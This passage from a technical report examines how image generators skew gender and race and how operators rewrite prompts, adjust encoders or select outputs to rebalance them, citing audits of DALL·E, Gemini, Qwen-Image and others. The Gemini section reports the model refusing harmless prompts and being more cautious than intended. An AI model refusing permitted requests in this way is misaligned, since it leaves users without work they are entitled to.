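| Count for every label, including unlabelled figures | 80 men, 20 women, 0 unlabelled | Hidden faces that look like balance |
| Share with its 95% interval | 20% women (13–29%) | Reading chance as bias |
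| Total variation distance from each named target | 0.30 from parity, 0.10 from the workforce | A score with no stated standard |
| Average and largest distance across prompts | Needs more prompts | Opposite skews that cancel out |
| Distance for gender and race combined | Needs race labels | Missing combinations such as Black men |
| Homogeneity gap, with the number of images per group | Needs a similarity measure | One group drawn with little variety |

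Total variation distance is the best choice for the main score because readers can convert it back into a number of images. It should be reported with its uncertainty. The interval of 13–29% women gives a distance of 0.21–0.37 from parity and 0.01–0.17 from the workforce. An auditor who also reports a composite score should include its components and the list of groups so that readers can recalculate it.

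## Rewriting the prompt to balance the output

An operator whose generator draws 20 women in 100 images can rewrite the prompt without changing the image model. This takes little effort and works even when the operator can't change the model's weights. The table shows four ways to do it for the prompt "a photo of a doctor".

| Method | What the image model works from | What decides the group |
|---|---|---|
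| General instruction | "a photo of a doctor, regardless of gender" | The image model |
| Random naming | "a photo of a female doctor" for some requests, "a photo of a male doctor" for the rest | The operator's random draw |
| Expansion by a language model | A paragraph describing one particular doctor, with clothes and a room | The language model, if it names a group |
| New system prompt | The user's own words, read or expanded under different standing instructions | The language model and the image model together |

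All four aim to change who appears, the first factor in the decomposition of P(image | prompt). They also affect the second factor, how each group is shown, because added words can change age, clothing, pose and setting as well as gender.

### What naming a group can achieve

Random naming is the only one of the four that lets the operator set a target directly. If the target is 30% women, the operator names a woman in 30% of requests. The result then depends on how well the image model obeys:

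share of women = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *t* is the fraction of prompts that name a woman, *a* is the fraction of those that return a woman, and *b* is the fraction of prompts naming a man that return a man. Naik and Nushi found that 24% of Stable Diffusion's images of "a female police officer" showed men, so *a* was 0.76 for that prompt. If *t* were 0.30 and every prompt naming a man returned a man, the share of women would be about 23%, barely above the 20% in the invented audit. To reach 30%, the operator would have to name a woman in 39% of prompts. An operator should therefore measure *a* and *b* for the generator in use before choosing *t*.

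Choosing the gender at random for each request also leaves some variation. If the generator always follows the rewritten prompt and the target is 30% women, a batch of 100 images would usually contain between 21 and 39 women. An operator who needs exactly 30 can shuffle a list of 30 "female" and 70 "male" prompts instead.

If the operator chooses gender and race at random but separately, those two choices set the share of every combination. If 30% of the people are women and 10% are Black, about 3% will be Black women, whatever the real workforce looks like. To match the workforce, the operator has to choose gender and race together, using the real share of each combination.

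When a language model writes the new prompt, the chance that a group appears becomes an average over everything it might write:

P(group | prompt) = Σ over rewritten prompts *r* of P(*r* | prompt) × P(group | *r*)

A skew can now come from either model. If the language model describes the doctor as "he" nine times in ten and the image model follows that description, about 10% of the doctors will be women, even if the image model would have drawn women half the time from the original prompt.

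### An early test of general instructions

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest method in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* Their benchmark, ENTIGEN, pairs neutral prompts with versions that add a clause about gender, skin colour or culture, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". They ran the prompts on minDALL·E, DALL·E-mini and an early Stable Diffusion, and found that the added clauses produced images of a wider range of social groups without reducing image quality. The phrase "irrespective of gender" seemed to cause much of the change in gender representation.

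This showed that those generators responded to a sentence about fairness. But such a sentence doesn't specify a proportion, so an operator can't use it to request 30% women rather than 50%. There is also no obvious reason for it to move the images toward any particular target, since few training captions would contain anything like it. Later results with newer generators were less encouraging.

### How OpenAI changed prompts for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

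In July 2022, OpenAI added a "new technique" to DALL·E 2, its public image generator, aiming to reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said it worked "at the system level", which would fit a change to the prompt, but didn't explain how.

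The only result OpenAI gave was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since the share of users who said so could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also doesn't show whether the images came closer to matching the world's population, because users might call a set of images diverse if it included a single visible minority face.

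The rewriting for DALL·E 3 is better documented. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the language model GPT-4 turned each ChatGPT user's request into a more detailed prompt for the image model. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly White, young and female, so OpenAI changed GPT-4's system prompt to make it describe a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified those details.

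OpenAI compared this change with a more expensive option, in which a second language model revised the prompt again. The scores combine several tests of how well the rewriting followed the company's guidelines, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

| System prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
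| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex. The tuned system prompt alone raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 16.3-point gain from the best combination. These tests also assessed the rewritten prompts, so a rewriter could do well on them even if some of its words had no effect on the image.

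OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change what the user meant, bring in biases of its own and go against the user's preferences. Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. Adding diversity can also contradict historical fact, as happened with Google's Gemini in 2024.

Specifying one person's demographic group in a prompt can change how another person in the picture looks. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist and gave a race only for the guitarist. When the guitarist was "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but "African" did not have this effect. A prompt rewriter for group scenes therefore needs to describe everyone in them, and an auditor needs to label people besides the main figure.

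### From rewriting to further training

OpenAI's next generator, released in March 2025, was part of the chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the generator with DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", with 20 images per prompt.

| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
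| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that returned more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that returned more than one race | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 through a chat model that called it as a tool, so the first column probably includes the effect of rewriting. If so, a large skew remained after rewriting. The figures also differ sharply from earlier ones. The trial images from 2023 were mostly of women, and Klassert and colleagues labelled only 43% of DALL·E 3's faces White for English occupation prompts. Trial users typed whatever they liked, while OpenAI's later test used a fixed set of prompts, and the rewriting instructions may have changed in between. An auditor therefore can't treat any of these numbers as a property of DALL·E 3 in general.

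OpenAI concludes that the newer generator is less biased on all of the company's metrics. Those metrics measure the spread across demographic groups, so they can improve even when one group's share falls. The share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% in images of individuals and from 13% to 4% in images of groups.

The improvement in gender was also small. For 54% of the prompts for one person, all 20 images showed the same gender. This would rarely happen by chance unless the true skew was severe. Even a generator that drew women only 10% of the time would return 20 men for only about one prompt in eight. OpenAI's entropy score for gender, where 1 means an even split, rose from 0.17 to 0.27. If every prompt had the same split, 0.27 would correspond to about 95 to 5. The pooled figure of 79% men looks milder because some prompts produce mostly women, which partly offsets the rest. Results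 for groups were much more balanced, with 56% men and an entropy of 0.95.

To improve further, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which changes the model's defaults instead of its instructions. The company's stated aim also changed: in 2022 it wanted to reflect the world's population, in 2023 it accepted that its defaults might not match any specific culture or region, and by 2025 its eventual goal was to adapt images to the user's location. Auditors would then have a different reference distribution for each country.

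### What OpenAI and Google publish now

OpenAI's two system cards for its 2026 image models contain no figures on gender, race or skin tone. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, deals mainly with how well OpenAI's filters catch images that break its rules. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, gives similar results for nine categories, such as sexual content, hate and self-harm. Neither card updates the 2025 comparison, so readers can't check whether the planned training worked.

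Google has also published less over time. Its 2024 report on Imagen 3 included demographic figures, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives no demographic shares. The card reports human ratings for skills such as rendering text, editing charts and drawing infographics. It lists blurry small text and inconsistent characters among the known limitations, but doesn't mention bias there. For more detail on safety, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the language model behind the generator.

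Outside audits fill part of the gap, but they tend to lag behind the products. The audits by Contreras and Balestri both predate ChatGPT Images 2.0. Companies also retire older models. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026, so nobody can now repeat the *KG-FairDiff* measurements of that model through OpenAI's API.

Rewriting itself is still standard. OpenAI's current developer guide explains that when a chat model calls the image tool, it automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". In the guide's example, the model takes a request for a cat hugging an otter and adds a line describing both animals as cute and friendly. The guide doesn't mention gender or race, but developers can see the revised text in a field called "revised_prompt".

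That field lets an auditor look for the source of a skew. Suppose 100 requests for the invented occupation return 20 women. If the revised prompts described 20 women and 80 men, the skew came from the language model. If they described 30 women, the image model didn't follow some of them. If they didn't mention gender, the image model filled it in, perhaps based on other details such as a beard or a dress. Each case needs a different fix, and an auditor can't distinguish them from the images alone.

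### When the language model adds to the skew

Park, An and colleagues (2025) asked in *Aligned but Stereotypical* whether language models make image generators more biased. Their benchmark, COMPBIAS, has 1,024 prompts, covering 256 occupations at four levels of detail each.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "A botanist" |
| One attribute | "An Asian botanist" |
| Attribute and context | "An Asian botanist is listening to music" |
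| Expanded | A long description written by Qwen2.5-7B, a language model |

They ran these prompts on eight generators. Four used conventional text encoders (two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of FLUX.1), and four processed them with a language model (SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2). Each generator produced ten images per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. For each attribute the prompt didn't specify, the team calculated a fairness discrepancy, which measures how far the images were from equal shares across categories. A score of 1 means every image fell into one category.

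The generators with language models were modestly more skewed on average, and followed the prompts more closely. When a second labelling model, InternVL3, scored six of the generators, the four conventional ones ranged from 0.806 to 0.842, while the two with language models, SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image, scored 0.862 and 0.867. With GPT-4o as the labeller, however, FLUX.1-Kontext, a conventional generator, scored higher (0.886) than SANA1.5 (0.859). The generators differ in their training data and image networks too, so this comparison can't show that the language model caused the difference.

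The expanded prompts show more directly how a language model can add a skew. Given only the occupation, Qwen2.5-7B described an agricultural scientist as a middle-aged man with a beard, a home health aide as a woman in her late 40s and a credit analyst as a young woman. Once such words are in the prompt, a different random seed is unlikely to change the person's gender. COMPBIAS has only one expanded prompt per occupation, so all ten images share the same description. A product that writes a new description for each request could produce more varied images if the descriptions themselves vary.

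### Naming one attribute can skew another

Average scores also rose when the prompt named one attribute, even though the score excludes that attribute. Park and colleagues give the example of "a female civil engineer", which often returned images of white women with blonde hair.

Their separate results for SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image, with InternVL3 as the labeller, locate the effect more exactly.

| Attribute scored | SANA1.5, neutral prompts | SANA1.5, another attribute named | Qwen-Image, neutral prompts | Qwen-Image, another attribute named |
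|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Ethnicity | 0.773 | 0.881 | 0.725 | 0.828 |
| Age | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.786 |
| Appearance | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.939 | 0.930 |

Ethnicity became much more skewed in both generators, while age and appearance became slightly less so. Each score with a named attribute covers only some of the occupations, so the difference in occupations may explain part of the change.

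An operator who randomly adds "female" to half the prompts may get 50% women but also narrow the range of ethnic groups. The result would still pass an audit that measures only gender. Naming gender and ethnicity together avoids the problem for those two attributes, though the range of other attributes may still narrow.

### How much the system prompt contributes

A system prompt can change the images without producing any new text for an auditor to read. SANA1.5 puts its instructions before the user's words and runs both through a language model, whose internal numbers guide the image network. Qwen-Image works similarly. Neither model's default instructions mention gender. They ask for details such as colour, shape, texture and spatial relationships, and the only mention of people is in one of SANA1.5's examples, a street scene with "a diverse crowd".

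Park and colleagues tested whether these instructions nevertheless add gender. For each neutral prompt, they compared the language model's numbers with the average numbers for male words such as "man" and "he" and for female words such as "woman" and "she":

gender association = similarity to male words − similarity to female words

Removing the system prompt narrowed the gap between the average similarity to male words, which fell from 0.712 to 0.705, and to female words, which rose from 0.682 to 0.692. The team also had the language model turn its internal numbers back into text. That text often contained gendered words the user had never typed when the default system prompt was in place, and far fewer when it was removed.

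The attributes in the decoded text matched those in the images 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because text and images that are both mostly male will often match even when one has no influence on the other. Park and colleagues treat the decoded text as a diagnostic, since some of these generators never write out a new prompt.

The images changed much less than the wording. Removing the system prompt lowered the average skew from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, although SANA1.5's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The default system prompt therefore causes only a small part of the skew in these two generators, and most of the skew must come from the language model's own associations or from the image network.

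### FAIRPRO

Deleting the system prompt also risks losing the extra detail that helps a generator follow instructions. Park and colleagues propose replacing it with one written for each request, a method they call FAIRPRO. The generator's own language model first lists the stereotypes, cultural assumptions or lack of diversity that might result from the user's prompt. It then writes a new system prompt to counter them, keeping any attribute the user specified. Finally, the generator processes the original user prompt under the new system prompt. For "a female data engineer", the figure should stay female while age and ethnicity vary.

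The extra step took about 1.6 seconds. This increased total time by 5% for Qwen-Image, which needs about 35 seconds per image, and by 23% for SANA1.5, which needs about 7 seconds. The method requires no training, but it requires access to the system prompt, which customers of a closed service may not have.

Average skew fell from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA1.5. Skew fell most for gender and ethnicity and barely changed for age, going from 0.978 to 0.958 in Qwen-Image. On prompts taken from *TIBET*, the average fell by less, from 0.847 to 0.821 for Qwen-Image and from 0.823 to 0.777 for SANA1.5, and Qwen-Image's score for appearance got slightly worse.

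Qwen-Image and SANA1.5 were still severely skewed after the remedy, more so than the invented generator is without one. The study uses three gender categories. If the third stays empty, an even split between men and women scores 0.50, and the invented audit's 80 men and 20 women score about 0.72. Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816, which is like moving every prompt from a 95/5 split to 87/13. SANA1.5's fell from 0.906 to 0.771, or from about 94/6 to 84/16.

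The team also compared FAIRPRO with simpler changes, using the 256 neutral prompts.

| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (default system prompt) | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Language model rewrites the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FAIRPRO | 0.804 | 0.746 |

FAIRPRO slightly lowered SANA1.5's score for how well its images matched the prompt, from 0.275 to 0.262. Qwen-Image's score stayed at 0.277.

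The fixed fairness instruction made both generators more skewed, although Park and colleagues mention this only for SANA1.5. ENTIGEN found the opposite for a general instruction, but the two tests used different generators and put the instruction in different places. The increases of 0.021 and 0.015 also come from a single run with fixed seeds, so they may not appear in another run. Even so, an operator should not assume that a general sentence about diversity will help.

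The poor result for rewriting the user's prompt applies to only one kind of rewriting. In the team's example, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which specifies varied surroundings but no demographic group. The team didn't test FAIRPRO against a rewriter that adds a randomly chosen gender and ethnicity to the prompt. Operators most need this comparison because the random method is simpler, needs no extra language model and lets them choose the target mix of genders and ethnicities.

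## When rewriting contradicts the facts or the user

A rewriter that adds a random gender and race to every prompt works for "a doctor", because the user specified neither. But it doesn't check whether the prompt or the historical facts already determine them, so it may contradict the user who asks for "a female doctor" or the history behind "a US senator in 1850".

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, sort prompts by what, if anything, determines the gender or other attributes of the person shown. The prompt "a farmer" leaves these attributes open. The meaning of the word determines gender for "actress", and an institutional rule determines it for "pope". For "president of the United States", the historical record determines gender, since no woman has held the office. A place name or the user's own adjectives can also determine an attribute.

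### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chat app generate images of people with a model called Imagen 2, and within three weeks the feature was a public embarrassment. Robertson reported in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that the prompt "a US senator from the 1800s" had returned what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man. No woman served in the Senate until 1922. For "a German soldier from 1943", a colleague of Robertson's got a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. But "the Founding Fathers" returned almost exclusively white men for Robertson, and Gemini refused to draw "an American president from the 1800s" at all.

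Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should show a range of people when a user asks for football players, but should follow the request when a user asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or people in a particular historical setting. He didn't say which part of the system had added the diversity, so his account doesn't confirm that prompt rewriting was the cause.

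Google began restoring images of people about six months later, with the newer Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying subscribers, in English first. Google said it had improved the technology and its evaluation sets, run red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and written clear product principles. It still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. It published no error rates for historical prompts, before or after the change, so outsiders couldn't tell how much its handling of them had improved.

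People can spot a wrongly depicted senator in a single image, but they have to count across a batch of images to find a gender or racial skew among doctors. A company that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to fix errors that are visible in a single image.

### How much accuracy a diversity instruction costs

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, made the first systematic measurement. They had GPT-4o list famous events from different periods and cultures, and the kinds of people who took part in each. A program then searched Wikipedia for evidence, and GPT-4o used that evidence to label the genders or racial groups involved. The resulting test, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

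The team asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw the faces of representative participants, with and without a diversity instruction, and labelled the faces with the FairFace classifier. One of their scores is the number of FairFace's seven racial groups that an image correctly includes or leaves out. The table gives that score for DALL·E 3, along with the average surplus of racial groups per image, converted from the paper's percentages.

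| Prompt | Groups correctly included or left out | Surplus groups per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The instructions lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about 8 points. It got about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong per image without them and about 3 with them. Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%. Some of the baseline error probably comes from FairFace or the labels rather than the generators.

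The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest, accuracy stayed the same or rose, presumably because several racial groups had taken part.

Accuracy recovered to above the plain prompt's level when a language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and added factual instructions to the prompt. The test favours this method because the team built the answer key with the same kind of Wikipedia search. Relying on the language model's memory instead was less consistent, scoring 66.1% with one instruction and 60.9% with the other. Telling the model to think step by step recovered most of the lost race accuracy, but its output could correctly state that only men had taken part and still include a plan to change that.

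The paper's main figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from real diversity levels, is less reliable. It is the average of two increases for race, about 50% and 63%, and two for gender, both over 300%. One of DALL·E 3's gender rows matches a Stable Diffusion row to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

### Do newer generators make the same mistake?

Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators on 60 terms, of which 20 were open, 20 had a fixed gender and 20 a fixed race. They drew 100 images per term and used two scores:

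precision = correct labels / labels that appear in the images

recall = correct labels that appear / labels that should appear

A generator that draws both men and women as popes has a precision of 0.5 for gender and a recall of 1, while one that draws only men as farmers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Nearly all the generators had high precision and much lower recall, so they usually showed too little variety. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, over-diversified more than the others but still had the best combined score, because that score weighs the two errors equally. An operator who considers a female pope worse than an all-male set of farmers would rank the generators differently.

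The team then tried several remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering every prompt towards a random gender and race lowered precision. Results were best when a language model, Llama 3, decided which attributes could vary before it rewrote the prompt. Llama 3 answered several times for each prompt, and the team used the majority answer.

*MMDT* (2025) scores eight generators on "overkill fairness", meaning historically inaccurate images produced in the pursuit of diversity. Zero is best, and scores ranged from 0.449 for DALL·E 3 to 0.636 for Amazon's Nova Canvas. *MMDT* concludes that generators sacrifice accuracy for fairness, but its scores can't show whether the pursuit of diversity caused the errors. Stable Diffusion XL has no built-in diversity instruction and still scored 0.510, so the score seems to include historical errors from any cause. *VMDT* (2025) extends the test to video generators.

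Image generators also get the past wrong even without a diversity rule. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, made 30,000 images with three open models, using prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 17th century". They compared the people in the images with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity. FLUX.1 Schnell drew too many men cooking in earlier centuries, and too many women in education in the 17th and 18th. The estimates are rough because they come from a language model and the prompts name no country. Comparing images with them can reveal large discrepancies, but not exactly what the shares should have been.

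The generators in these four image tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often a current product would repeat Gemini's mistake. Indirect evidence suggests that looking up facts helps newer models. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) found that a search agent made images from Nano Banana Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image model, more accurate on prompts that require specialised knowledge. With Qwen-Image, the agent sometimes retrieved the right facts, but the generator still drew them wrongly. The test wasn't about demographics, but it suggests that an operator should check the finished image as well as the rewritten prompt.

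### Changing neutral prompts and leaving explicit ones alone

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved that accuracy and variety limit each other when a question has one correct group. If a generator picks the right one of *k* groups in a fraction *a* of its images, the highest possible evenness, measured as normalised entropy, is

−[*a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / ln *k*

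With two groups and 90% accuracy, evenness can't exceed 0.47, and with full accuracy it is zero. But this limit applies only when the same prompts have to meet the goals of both accuracy and balance. An operator can sort the prompts first, then aim for accuracy on one set and balance on the other.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses "difference awareness" to mean recognising when groups should be treated differently. It separates factual cases, such as the US military draft, which applies only to men, from cases that depend on values. By that distinction, the 1850 senator is a factual case, while the right mix of doctors depends on values. The paper's tests on ten language models showed that existing ways of reducing bias may backfire when a difference is legitimate.

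*BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generation. It changes the numbers that the text encoder produces from the user's text, without changing the text itself.

1. **Find the gender directions.** The method encodes pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a male person who works as a doctor" and the female version. The differences between them show which directions in the encoder's numbers carry gender.
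2. **Remove them.** A projection deletes the part of each prompt's numbers that lies along those directions.
3. **Push the other way.** A generated person still has to look like someone, and without gender information the generator falls back on its default. A calibration term therefore shifts prompts towards the gender that the generator draws too rarely.

To measure the effect on neutral prompts, the team generated 100 images for each of ten stereotyped occupations. Skew is the percentage of images showing the more common gender, averaged across the occupations, so the invented audit would score 80. The misclassification rate is how often a prompt that specifies a man or a woman produces an image of the other gender. The table includes a rival method, *FairImagen* (2025).

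| Method | Skew, FLUX.1-dev | Wrong gender | Skew, FLUX.1-schnell | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 0% | 98.5 | 0% |
| BioPro without calibration | 92.1 | 0% | 97.1 | 0% |
| *FairImagen* | 72.5 | 0% | 64.6 | 0% |
| BioPro | 67.8 | 0.2% | 60.4 | 0.2% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the calibration, which pushes towards the rarer gender, rather than from deleting the stereotype. The remaining skew is more than sampling noise, because a perfectly balanced generator would score about 54 with 100 images per occupation, while BioPro scores 67.8, a split of about 68 to 32.

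The low error rate is encouraging but covers only the easiest cases. The explicit prompts say "a man" or "a woman", and Friedrich and colleagues observed that generators handle such wording better than a term like "pope", which only implies a gender. BioPro includes a step to sort neutral inputs from explicit ones, but Lin and colleagues used it only for captioning photographs and left it out for image generation because so few errors occurred. "A US senator in 1850" contains no gendered word, so BioPro might well add women to the image, but the study didn't test such prompts. By contrast, *FairImagen* kept historically male roles male in its own test, where a prompt-based method added women.

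Sorting also produces errors. In the captioning test with the model LLaVA-1.5, BioPro reduced the share of captions with gendered words from 36.2% to 23.0% when the person's gender was unclear, but also from 80.3% to 68.7% when it was clear.

### A decision rule for four prompts

A rewriter can ask these questions in order, separately for each attribute:

1. **Do the user's words state or imply it?** If so, keep it, even against history. Someone who asks for a Black woman as a senator in 1850 may be illustrating a novel.
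2. **Does a rule or the historical record fix it?** If so, state it in the prompt, after looking it up if there is any doubt.
3. **Does the prompt name a place, period or community?** If so, draw from that population.
4. **Is it still open?** Then apply the operator's chosen target, whether parity or workforce shares.

| Prompt | Gender | Race | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Open | Open | Gender and race, towards the target |
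| "a female doctor" | Fixed by the user | Open | Race, towards the target |
| "a US senator in 1850" | Fixed by history: male | Fixed by history: white | Age, face, build |
| "a family in Lagos" | Open | Mostly fixed by place | Family make-up, home, dress, income |

The second prompt needs active help with race, since Park and colleagues found that naming one attribute can narrow the range of ethnic groups.

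It is hard to decide whether to rewrite a prompt about people in Lagos. The argument against showing four racial groups in equal shares is that nearly everyone in the city is Black, so the images would misrepresent it as badly as Gemini misrepresented the Senate. Critics of Gemini made the same complaint when "a Swedish woman" returned mostly women of colour. But leaving the prompt alone may also produce inaccurate images. In the American audit by Mucher and colleagues, results differed most from the census for surnames and places with a Black share above 40%, though whether this holds for a Nigerian city is untested.

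The argument against always drawing Lagos the same way is that a generator can get race right and still reduce the city to a stereotype. Smith and colleagues note that generated images of cultures are often caricatures. If every image shows a barefoot family outside a tin-roofed house, the images match the city's racial makeup but leave out its flats, offices, mosques, churches and gated estates. Lagos also has residents of Lebanese, Indian and Chinese descent, and a rule that always draws the majority would leave them out.

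The two arguments mostly concern different attributes, so a rewriter can satisfy much of both by keeping the racial mix close to the city's and varying homes, clothes, ages and incomes widely. They still conflict over small minorities. If a group makes up 1% of residents, accurate sampling would include it in only about 4% of four-image batches, and showing it more often would make the group more visible but the sample less accurate. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić regard this balance as an open problem. They cite research suggesting that users accept diversity more readily when the image gives it an authentic context, which favours describing a Lebanese-Nigerian family in a recognisable Lagos shop over adding a randomly chosen race to the prompt.

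## Filtering and selecting finished images

An operator can also leave the prompt alone and filter the finished images. Filtering can mean output selection, in which the operator generates more images than needed and keeps those that fill a demographic quota. It can also mean using a safety filter, which blocks prompts or images that seem to break content rules, such as a ban on nudity. A safety filter has no demographic target, but it can still change who appears if it blocks one group more often than another.

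### What selection can and can't change

If 20% of a generator's images show women, an operator who wants 100 images split evenly between women and men can generate 250. About 50 will show women, and the operator keeps those along with 50 of the 200 that show men, and discards the other 150. If the target is 30% women, to match the workforce, generating about 150 images is enough.

If the labels are correct, the women in the balanced batch are a random sample of the women the generator produces for that prompt. Selection therefore changes who appears, the first factor in the decomposition of P(image | prompt), but not how they are shown. For example, a quota applied to the generators that Mucher and colleagues audited would add Black figures without making them look less alike.

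The cost depends on how rare the group is:

average number of draws = images wanted / group's share of the output

If 5% of a generator's images show women, getting two images of women takes 2 / 0.05 = 40 draws on average. But 40 draws produce at least two only about 60% of the time, and the operator would have to allow 93 draws to be 95% sure of getting them. Some current generators would need even more. In Balestri's 2026 audit, women appeared in 0.8% of GPT Image's images of "a human being", so getting two would take about 250 draws on average. Across both generators in that audit, 3.6% of the figures were labelled as a race other than White, so getting two of them would take about 56 draws.

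An operator can also select for how people are depicted, for example by keeping only images of women who are doing the job instead of posing. But each added condition multiplies the number of images needed. If 5% of the images show women and a quarter of those women are working, the operator must generate 160 images on average to get two suitable ones. Selection also fails when the generator never draws what the operator wants. *Disability Representations* (2024) reports that 98–100% of the images of "a disabled man" or "a disabled woman" from three generators showed a wheelchair. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) found nearly the same for "a person with a disability". An operator who wanted to show someone with hearing loss would have almost nothing to select from.

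Adding "female" to the prompt usually requires generating far fewer images than selection does, because most of the images then show a woman. But selection leaves the user's prompt unchanged, so no added word can narrow the range of ethnic groups, as happened in the tests by Park and colleagues.

### How classifier errors spoil a quota

In a live product, a program has to label the images because people would be too slow. Suppose a generator produces 50 images of women and 950 of men, and the program labels 90% of the women and 95% of the men correctly. It labels 45 of the women and about 48 of the men as women, so only about 49% of the images labeled as women show women. Almost all the images labeled as men show men, so a batch selected to be half women by these labels would contain only about 25% women.

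| Women in the generator's output | Images kept as women that show women | Women in a batch reported as 50/50 | Draws for two images labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 52% | 4 |
| 20% | 82% | 42% | 9 |
| 5% | 49% | 25% | 22 |
| 1% | 15% | 8% | 34 |

The same program works well on a balanced generator but badly on a very skewed one, where the operator needs it most. Its errors also make selection seem to require fewer images than it does. If 5% of the generated images show women, the program fills a quota of two women after about 22 images instead of 40, because it mistakes some men for women.

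These figures assume that errors are independent, so that the program has the same 5% chance of mislabelling every man, whatever he looks like and however it labelled the previous image. That is doubtful for images from a single prompt, which often look alike. If the generator keeps drawing the same long-haired man and the program repeatedly labels him a woman, those images could fill much of the women's half.

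Independence matters even more if the operator adds a second program and keeps an image as showing a woman only when both programs agree that it does. If the second program is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about 94% of the images kept this way would show women. If both programs make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 49%.

Errors can also change how women look in the selected images. If a program recognises women more easily when they have long hair and make-up, selection will favour images of such women and make the batch more stereotyped than the generator's output.

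Some labelling programs give no label for many people. In *VISTA* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen2-VL refused to answer in 51% of cases when the person was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. If an operator discarded unlabelled images, getting a labelled image of an Asian person would take about 31% more attempts than getting one of a Black person, even if the generator drew both equally often. Four of the six models tested refused in at most 2.2% of cases for any group, so the operator can avoid this problem by choosing one of those.

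An auditor can't check a selected batch with the program that selected it, because that program will always count exactly 50% women. The usual correction for classifier error doesn't help either, because selection has concentrated the mislabelled men in the half labelled as women. The correction would raise the estimate from 50% to 53%, when the true share is 25%. The auditor needs people to label the images, or a program that makes different mistakes.

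### Stepping in before a group disappears

*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that monitors finished images without discarding any. A program labels each image and adds an instruction to the next prompt when a group has been absent for too long. The method is therefore a form of prompt rewriting, but like selection, it relies on image labels.

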